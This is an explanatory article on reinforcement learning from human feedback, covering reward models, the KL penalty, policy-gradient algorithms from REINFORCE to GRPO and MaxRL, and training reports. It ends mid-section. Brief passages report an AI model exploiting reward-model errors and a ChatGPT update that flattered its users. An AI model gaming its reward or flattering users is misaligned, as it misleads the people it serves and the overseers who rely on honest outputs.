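# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its algorithms, its limits, and whether current methods are weak optimisers

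## How a chatbot is trained with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique for training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by scoring each output. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and adjusts to a numerical reward, then changes the original system so that its outputs score higher. The technique suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers helped them more.

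The method is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach behaviours like a backflip, for which a reward is hard to write by hand. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Their raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

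### From text predictor to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses the prompt "Do you know who the South African president is?" as its running example. The prompt comes from PRISM, a dataset of the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries.

Training starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of text. A base model treats a question as the opening of a document. It may continue with an answer or with more questions, since web pages do both. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, gives a real example. Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about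 the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on those answers. For the South African question, a contractor might write "The president of South Africa is Cyril Ramaphosa", and each training step makes that wording a little more probable, token by token. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned on roughly 13,000 prompts. Existing models can also write the examples. In a May 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI describes fine-tuning on ideal responses from humans or other models.

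SFT requires someone to write the ideal answer, and it doesn't show the model what to avoid. Lambert writes that SFT teaches the model specific next tokens, whereas RLHF trains on whole responses, showing the model both better and worse kinds.

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. As a simplified example, suppose that after SFT the chatbot can answer the question in only two ways, with "Jacob Zuma" or with a sentence naming Cyril Ramaphosa, and that it gives each answer half the time. Those two probabilities are its policy for that prompt. A real policy assigns probabilities to vastly more answers, but the arithmetic is the same.

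### Two answers and a score

Next, a person compares the answers. In the PRISM example, the older model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 gave a longer answer, which named Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, and the comparison records only that choice. The reason may have been that Zuma had left office, or that GPT-4 wrote a fuller sentence or added a polite caveat.

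When developers collect comparisons for training, the candidate answers usually come from the model itself or closely related models. Ouyang and colleagues gave each labeller between four and nine answers to rank, which yields 6 to 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, such as marks out of ten, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

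The reward model turns these verdicts into scores. It is typically a language model whose final layer, the one that predicts tokens, makes way for a layer that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the score of answer A to some prompt. The standard link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

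If the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer scores 1, the formula predicts that a person will prefer the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. One point of reward is equivalent to about 174 Elo points.

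The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so a reward of 2 means nothing on its own, and developers have to choose a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that their contractors' demonstration answers averaged 0.

Training the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chose Ramaphosa and 1.31 when the person chose Zuma. Reducing the penalty over tens of thousands of prompts raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

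Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate such a score can be. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. So the reward models matched a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would. These figures are close to the 73% above only by coincidence. If each labeller had a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response in every pair, two independent labellers would agree only about 61% of the time. The formula also assumes that all labellers share a single scale of quality. Liu and colleagues treat this as one of the method's main statistical problems, because annotators differ in values, expertise and attention. A reward model estimates what a certain group of people would pick,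 and training can exploit its errors.

### The reinforcement-learning step

The next stage needs no further human feedback. The chatbot receives a prompt and samples an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. One prompt, one sampled answer and its reward make up an episode. With the toy policy, one episode might be the South African question, the answer "Jacob Zuma" and a reward of 1, and the next might have the Ramaphosa answer and a reward of 2. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked any answers.

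These episodes are short by the standards of reinforcement learning. A program learning an Atari game makes a long series of moves and sees the screen change after each. A chatbot chooses its answer token by token, but in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the model received a reward only for the complete summary, and the episode ended there. This simplified setting, in which the model faces one situation, makes one choice and receives one reward, is called a contextual bandit. When a chatbot works as an agent, running code or searching the web before it replies, an episode can instead be the whole run.

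If the policy were trained only to maximise the score, it could drift towards badly written text that scores well. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded continuations of book passages for positive sentiment, and they note that optimising that score without a constraint would lead to incoherent text. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and to penalise the policy for diverging from it.

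The charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Writing π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model, x for a prompt and y for an answer:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the toy policy goes from giving the Ramaphosa answer half the time to always giving it, the divergence from its starting point is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy always gives an answer that the reference model gave once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8 nats. Strengthening a behaviour the model already has therefore produces a much smaller divergence than introducing a quite new one.

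The training objective puts the two parts together:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

𝔼 is the average over prompts and sampled answers, and β is a number the developer chooses to set the size of the penalty for drift. For the toy policy, with scores of 2 and 1 and β set to 1, the calculation is as follows.

| Probability of the Ramaphosa answer | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
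|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the reference model) | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 73% | 1.73 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

The best policy here gives the better answer 73% of the time and the worse one otherwise, even though the reward model clearly ranks one above the other. Liu and colleagues derive the general rule that the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e to the power r/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 99.995% of the time. The reward model is the same in both cases, so how far its scores move the chatbot depends almost entirely on β, the penalty on drift.

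Training estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers because it cannot sum over every possible answer. For each sampled answer, it multiplies the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref by β and subtracts the result from the reward. Over many samples, the amount subtracted averages β times the KL divergence.

The reward term pulls the policy towards answers that people would prefer. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the KL term. It keeps the policy varied, so that it continues to explore and does not collapse onto one stock answer. It also keeps the answers close to the sort of text on which the reward model was trained, since the scores are less trustworthy elsewhere. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only style. Even with the KL term, Ouyang and colleagues found that their policy got worse on several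 standard language tests, and they reduced the decline by mixing ordinary next-token training back in.

### Where the reward comes from

Nothing in the objective requires that r come from a person. Developers now use three sources, often in the same model.

Human comparisons are the original source of feedback in RLHF and give the method its name. The judges can be users as well as contractors. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

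An AI system can make the comparisons instead, following written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from the AI developer Anthropic, people still compared answers for helpfulness, while a language model judged harmlessness. The model saw two answers in a multiple-choice question and picked one. These picks train a reward model as human picks would, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. This is far cheaper than human labelling, but any bias in the judging model passes into the reward.

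The remaining source is a verifiable reward, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the model family to which Lambert's example belongs, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. It kept the RLHF objective and used a checking function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other suitable domains, including computer code (checked by running unit tests), formal proofs, games, and factual questions that can be checked against a database.

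A verifiable reward can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. The *Guide* claims that only the first can happen, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, address both and had to correct for the second in training. A checker also covers only some qualities of an answer. A database lookup would have caught the mistake about Jacob Zuma, but it would not have rewarded the advice to consult a recent source, and it cannot assess tone or tact. Liu and colleagues therefore regard verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback.

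When the reward comes from human comparisons, the main difficulty is estimating a noisy and contested quantity. A checker usually gives a cleaner reward, but on a hard problem the model may sample many answers before one earns anything. Results about one kind of reward therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other, although both methods are called reinforcement learning. Checkers have not replaced human judges. In 2025, when most attention was on models trained to reason, the newsletter Interconnects still called RLHF and its relatives "absolutely central to current models".

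### A disputed description

People who work with this process disagree about whether current methods are weak optimisers, and by what measure. One camp calls the process barely reinforcement learning, a light adjustment to a model already trained by next-token prediction. Another calls it a very strong optimiser that will find whatever raises the reward, whether or not the developer meant to reward it. Discussing an April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users, the lecturer in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* offers the intuition that reinforcement learning "will always optimize the easiest objective to move".

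## The reinforcement-learning algorithms, step by step

Both camps describe the same kind of update, which makes each sampled answer slightly more or less likely according to its reward. The algorithms differ in how they use the reward to set the size and direction of that change, and in how they keep noisy rewards from damaging the model.

One example illustrates all the algorithms. A model gets a maths problem with a known answer and samples four solutions. A checker gives the correct solution 1 and the other three 0. This is a verifiable reward, but the same formulas apply to scores from a reward model.

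### The policy gradient

Write θ for the model's parameters. The expected reward on a prompt x is the sum, over every possible answer y, of the answer's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Training needs the gradient of J, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The rewards don't depend on θ, so the gradient is the same sum with ∇π in place of π. Nobody can compute a sum over every possible answer, but a standard identity from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, turns it into an average:

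$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$$

A few sampled answers are enough to estimate an average. The update uses only the checker's score, r(y), so the checker can be any program or a person. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log π is a sum over tokens, which next-token training already computes. The update amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its reward. In the example the weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the update is a small supervised step on the correct solution, and the other three have no effect.

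### REINFORCE and the baseline

Raw rewards make poor weights, as a simplified model shows. Suppose the model has one parameter, which sets its probability p of solving the problem through a sigmoid, and p is 25%. Then ∇log π is 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one, and the true gradient is p(1 − p), or 0.1875. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, a sampled answer contributes 0.75 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true gradient.

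Adding 100 to every reward should change nothing, because only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful. The average does stay at 0.1875, but the individual samples become 75.75 and −25, with a standard deviation of about 44. Training would need about 54,000 samples to reduce the noise in the average to the size of the signal.

The cure is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the average gradient alone, because probabilities always sum to one:

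$$\mathbb{E}[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta \,] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The argument holds for any b that does not depend on the sampled answer. With the average reward as the baseline, the samples become 0.5625 and 0.0625, and the standard deviation falls to 0.22, which is also below the 0.32 for the original 0-and-1 rewards without a baseline.

The difference r − b is the advantage, and the algorithm that uses it in this plain form is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

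$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, (r - b)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which Lambert suspects is a backronym. A common baseline is the running average of all rewards so far. If that average is 0.25, the four solutions get advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so the wrong ones now also contribute to the update.

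### PPO

Sampling long answers is slow, so developers would like to take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, though, the batch comes from a policy that no longer exists. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio, which compares a token's probability now with its probability when the model sampled it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

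If a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time and has 0.15 now, ρ is 1.5. Multiplying the advantage A by ρ reweights the old sample as if it came from the new policy. Left alone, ratios far from 1 can produce destructively large updates, so PPO clips them. Its objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

with ε often set to 0.2. Take a token from the correct solution, with an advantage of 0.75 and a ratio of 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.125. The clipped term replaces 1.5 with 1.2 and gives 0.9. The minimum is 0.9, a constant, so its gradient is zero and this token gets no further push from this batch. Nothing pulls the ratio back to 1.2, and updates to other tokens may still carry it higher.

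If the same token came from a wrong solution with an advantage of −0.25, the unclipped term would be −0.375 and the clipped term −0.3. The minimum is the unclipped term, so training keeps lowering the token's probability. Clipping stops an update only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction.

On the first gradient step of each batch, every ratio is 1, so PPO's clipping has no effect. Lambert notes that language-model training often takes only one step per batch, in which case clipping is never used. Tülu 3 took four passes per batch for its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

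PPO's other addition is a learned baseline. A value network, usually another copy of the language model, predicts the eventual reward from each partial answer. Say it predicts 0.25 at the start of the correct solution and 0.60 after a well-chosen substitution. The rise of 0.35 suggests that the substitution helped, so its tokens can receive more credit than the rest. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual way of doing this, adds up the changes in prediction:

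$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

V(s_t) is the prediction before token t. With λ at 0, a token's advantage is the change it caused in the prediction. With λ at 1, the advantage is the rewards still to come minus V(s_t), which for the first token is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Low values of λ reduce noise, but any error in the value network then affects the update directly.

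PPO for RLHF takes a lot of memory and compute because it keeps four models in memory: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and the value network. It trains the policy and the value network at the same time.

### RLOO and GRPO

A language model can answer the same prompt as often as anyone likes, so the other answers can supply the baseline and the value network can go. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each of K answers with the average of the others:

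$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

The correct solution scores 1 and the others average 0, so its advantage is 1. Each wrong solution scores 0 and the others average one third, so its advantage is −0.33. RLOO leaves an answer's own reward out of its baseline because the proof above requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer. It also drops the probability ratio and the clipping.

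Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper and used for its reasoning model R1, also drops the value network but keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. In the example, r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.433, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. Code that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, the default in PyTorch, gives 1.5 and −0.5. GRPO also usually puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, whereas RLOO and PPO subtract it from the reward.

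| Method | Baseline | Correct solution | Each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | none | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE | running average (0.25 here) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | average of the other answers | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | group average, then divide by std | 1.73 | −0.58 |

These methods are very close apart from the division. Lambert shows that subtracting the group mean and multiplying by K/(K − 1), which is 4/3 here, gives the RLOO advantage exactly.

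RLOO and GRPO drop the value model and give every token of an answer the same advantage. Training therefore makes correct steps in a failed solution less likely and unnecessary steps in a successful one more likely. Only averaging over many answers corrects these errors. However, both methods need much less memory than PPO. When a checker replaces the reward model and there is no KL penalty, as is common in training for reasoning, the policy is the only one of PPO's four models still needed.

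### Two routes without a policy gradient

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, trains the policy on human comparisons with no reward model and no sampling. It starts from the earlier formula for the optimal policy, with its factor of e to the power r/β. Solving that formula for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels, and the policy can stand in for the reward model in the usual loss on each pair:

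$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)} \right)$$

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to 0.63. The maths example would supply three pairs, each consisting of the correct solution and one of the wrong ones. In its basic form, DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs, not from the current model's own attempts.

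Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples several answers from the model, keeps the best by reward, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on what it kept, often for several rounds. With the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, it trains on the correct solution and discards the others, which gives the same update as the raw-reward policy gradient, up to a constant factor. The two methods differ when no answer is good, because a version of rejection sampling that always keeps the top-ranked answer will train on the least bad one.

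### A test of PPO's extra parts

PPO became the standard algorithm for RLHF largely because the early RLHF papers used it. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested which of its components were worth keeping. They fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters, Pythia and Llama, on a dataset of summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Within each setting, all the methods that sampled during training optimised the same reward model. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, then compared the outputs with the datasets' original completions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. RAFT is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that keeps the best of k answers.

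| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Plain REINFORCE beat PPO in every comparison, by 3 to 23 points, and RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32. RLOO also tolerated a bad reward signal better than RAFT. When the experimenters added heavy noise to the reward model's scores, RAFT's training reward dropped much further than RLOO's, because RAFT relies entirely on ranking one answer correctly.

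Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to the policy's starting point. PPO comes from a setting where the policy starts out random, gradient estimates are very noisy, and one oversized update can ruin the run. After pretraining and SFT, a language model puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so the gradients are less noisy and PPO's protections are rarely needed. Their other measurements fit this explanation. Reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, which means that relying on the value network's predictions hurt more than the reduction in noise helped. Clipping affected under 5% of the loss per batch, and turning it off helped slightly if anything.

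On the Llama dialogues, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Replies that short probably reflect a bad training run, and a better-tuned PPO might have closed much of the 32-point gap. The 10-point gap on summaries is easier to believe. The study also had no human judges and covered only rewards from a reward model. It used short answers and fresh samples, the conditions under which clipping matters least.

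If this explanation is right, crude estimators do well in RLHF because the starting model has already narrowed the search to a small set of plausible answers. Their success would then be little evidence that they could search a wider set well, or that they are strong optimisers.

### When every answer gets the same reward

If all four solutions are wrong, every reward is 0 and the group mean is 0, so both RLOO and GRPO give each solution an advantage of 0. The group then contributes no gradient, except from a KL penalty if there is one. The same happens when all four are right.

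If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of n samples contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

At a 25% success rate, 68% of groups of four are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. At a 1% success rate, only about 15% of groups of 16 are mixed, and the computation used on the other 85% is wasted. Quadrupling the group size to 64 raises the mixed share to 47%. The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 1% of the time.

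Reward models rarely give exact ties, so this is mainly a problem for verifiable rewards. With reward models, GRPO can instead exaggerate tiny differences. If four answers score 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00, dividing by the standard deviation gives them nearly the same advantages as one clear success and three failures. The 0.01 difference may be only error in the reward model.

Drawing more samples does not fully solve the problem, because the average gradient itself shrinks when rewards barely vary. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the size of the expected gradient on a prompt is at most

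$$6\, L\, \gamma \cdot \text{std}(r)^{2/3}$$

where L is the answer length, γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. The average reward does not appear, so a model can be stuck at a bad reward as easily as at a good one. The single-parameter model shows the effect in miniature. Its gradient, p(1 − p), is exactly the variance of the reward, which is 0.19 at a 25% success rate and 0.0099 at 1%. A supervised step on a correct answer has gradient 1 − p, which at a 1% success rate is 0.99, a hundred times larger.

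Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using PPO on the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the starting model's answers all earned about the same low reward. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the model often continued the passage instead of answering. Reinforcement learning raised the reward on such prompts less than on others, and much less than SFT did.

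Too few samples could also have caused that pattern, so the same team built small classification tasks with few enough outputs to compute the expected gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on the prompts with little variation, while supervised training reached one quickly. For a simplified linear model, the team proved that reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/std², while supervised training needs time at most proportional to log(1/std).

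On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached a training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for variety all lowered the reward. SFT followed by PPO reached 0.54. Running SFT for only 40% of the usual steps on 1% of the labelled prompts gave 96% of the reward that full SFT made possible. SFT makes good answers likely enough for sampling to find them. These experiments used small models and no reward learned from human feedback, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current chatbots, although the theorem does not depend on scale.

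This is in tension with *Back to Basics*, which argues that a concentrated starting policy helps by keeping gradient variance low. The concentration helps only if the few answers the policy favours earn different rewards, and it stalls training if they all earn the same.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

The recent algorithms mostly patch specific faults in GRPO and PPO, and nearly all the work concerns verifiable rewards.

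DAPO, an open-source training recipe from 2025, discards groups in which every answer got the same reward, because they provide no gradient. It keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. This method, called dynamic sampling, still uses computation to generate the discarded answers.

**Standard reinforcement learning gives too little weight to hard problems.** It maximises the success rate p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method called MaxRL, which instead maximises log p, as supervised training does. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets about a hundred times the weight of one it nearly always solves.

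MaxRL changes one line of GRPO's code, dividing by the mean of the group's rewards instead of their standard deviation. The four solutions then get advantages of 3, −1, −1 and −1. If only one of 16 solutions is correct, its advantage is 15 under MaxRL, compared with 3.9 under GRPO and 1 under RLOO.

Finite samples can't reach log p itself. The paper starts from the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

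in which (1 − p)^k is the chance that k samples all fail. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Averaging the gradient over just the successful answers among N samples is an unbiased estimate for the first N terms, which correspond to a weighted sum of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, for k from 1 to N. (The one-line version, which also subtracts the baseline, covers N − 1 terms.) Extra samples therefore improve the objective as well as reducing noise, a property that *RL2ML* (2026), a follow-up, sets out to preserve in a wider family of methods. The weights below multiply the gradient of p for a problem at each success rate.

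| Objective | 1% solved | 25% solved | 99% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (REINFORCE, RLOO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, first 16 terms | 14.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| log p | 100 | 4 | 1.0 |

GRPO also gives extra weight to hard problems, but it gives just as much to nearly solved ones. Dr. GRPO, an earlier variant, removes the division by the standard deviation, which restores equal weights. Lambert points out that this also loses some of the signal from problems where a single sample succeeds.

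The largest MaxRL experiments trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result. An image-classification test is more informative because it allowed a comparison with exact maximisation of log p. REINFORCE barely improved from a low starting accuracy even with many samples per image, while MaxRL came close to exact supervised training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* concludes that some limits attributed to reinforcement learning come from the choice of objective. These results are good evidence that the usual algorithms perform worse than they could, but they cover only rewards of 0 or 1 and fresh samples. The current method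 does not cover scores from a reward model.

**Silenced tokens.** When PPO or GRPO clips a token, the token gets no gradient at all. This hits rare tokens hardest. A token at 90% can never reach a ratio of 1.2, while one at 1% hits the limit at 1.2%, and it may be the start of an important reasoning step. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28. CISPO, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, clips the weight and leaves the gradient in place:

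$$\text{clip}(\rho)\, A\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta$$

Here the clipped ratio is a fixed multiplier. With the same limit of 1.2, the token whose ratio was 1.5 would still contribute to the update with a weight of 1.2, whereas under PPO it would contribute nothing.

**Unstable ratios.** Each answer gets one reward, but PPO and GRPO compute a ratio for every token. In large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, these ratios can fluctuate sharply, and one extreme token can dominate an update. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. In a 2,000-token answer where one token has a ratio of 1.5 and all the others have a ratio of 1, the answer's ratio is 1.0002. GSPO therefore needs a narrower clipping range, typically 0.9997 to 1.0004.

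Standard GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer is therefore penalised a tenth as much as each token in a 100-token one, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. DAPO weights every token in the batch equally. Dr. GRPO divides every answer's total loss by the same fixed length, which has a similar effect.

**Mismatch between sampler and trainer.** Reasoning models can write 100,000 tokens for one answer, and an agent's run may last minutes. To avoid leaving hardware idle, developers let one set of machines generate answers while another updates the model. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, distinguishes two mismatches that result. The sampling machines run an older copy of the model, and even with identical parameters their software computes slightly different probabilities, because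 it uses different numerical routines and lower precision. The policy-gradient proof assumes that the policy being trained generated the samples. That is never exactly true in this setup, and in bad cases the reward collapses.

Truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, capped at a constant such as 2. The cap introduces a little bias but prevents extreme ratios from dominating the update. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) addresses a different part of the error. The average of ∇log π is zero under the trainer's own probabilities, which is why baselines add no bias, but it is not zero under the sampler's. In the single-parameter model, if the trainer's success probability is 0.25 and the sampler's is 0.30, the average is 0.05. Multiplying this by the average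 advantage gives a steady drift. When the average advantage is positive, the drift pulls the trainer towards the sampler, regardless of which token was sampled.

GRPO's advantages average zero over a group of responses, but the drift remains because the average is positive for responses that begin with a promising opening. Score centering subtracts the sampler's average gradient from each token's gradient. In tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat corrections based on importance sampling, and combining the two can help further.

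Zhang goes further and stops using the ratio as a multiplier. His method penalises KL divergence from the sampler instead of from a separate reference model. The best policy under that penalty has a known formula, and the method fits the trainer to it by least squares. It needs no value network, and it needs only one answer per prompt, which would matter most for long agent runs, where a group of 16 means 16 full attempts at the task.

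## What developers of deployed chatbots say they run

Most of what outsiders know about how deployed chatbots are trained comes from technical reports that developers publish with their models. Some reports give step counts and training costs, while others give little more than the words "reinforcement learning".

### Training on preferences, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI's account of InstructGPT is still one of the most complete. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and to save money they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. PPO then ran for 256,000 episodes on the 31,000 unlabelled prompts, so the model attempted each prompt about eight times. The episodes ran in 500 batches of 512, and answers could be up to 1,000 tokens long.

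For the 175-billion-parameter model, the PPO stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) SFT took 4.9 and the pretraining of GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the PPO stage used about 1.6% as much computation as pretraining. The reinforcement learning alone used less, because the 60 includes the next-token training that OpenAI mixed in, at eight pretraining examples per episode. Labellers preferred the resulting answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so a better prompt could recover part of what the training had achieved.

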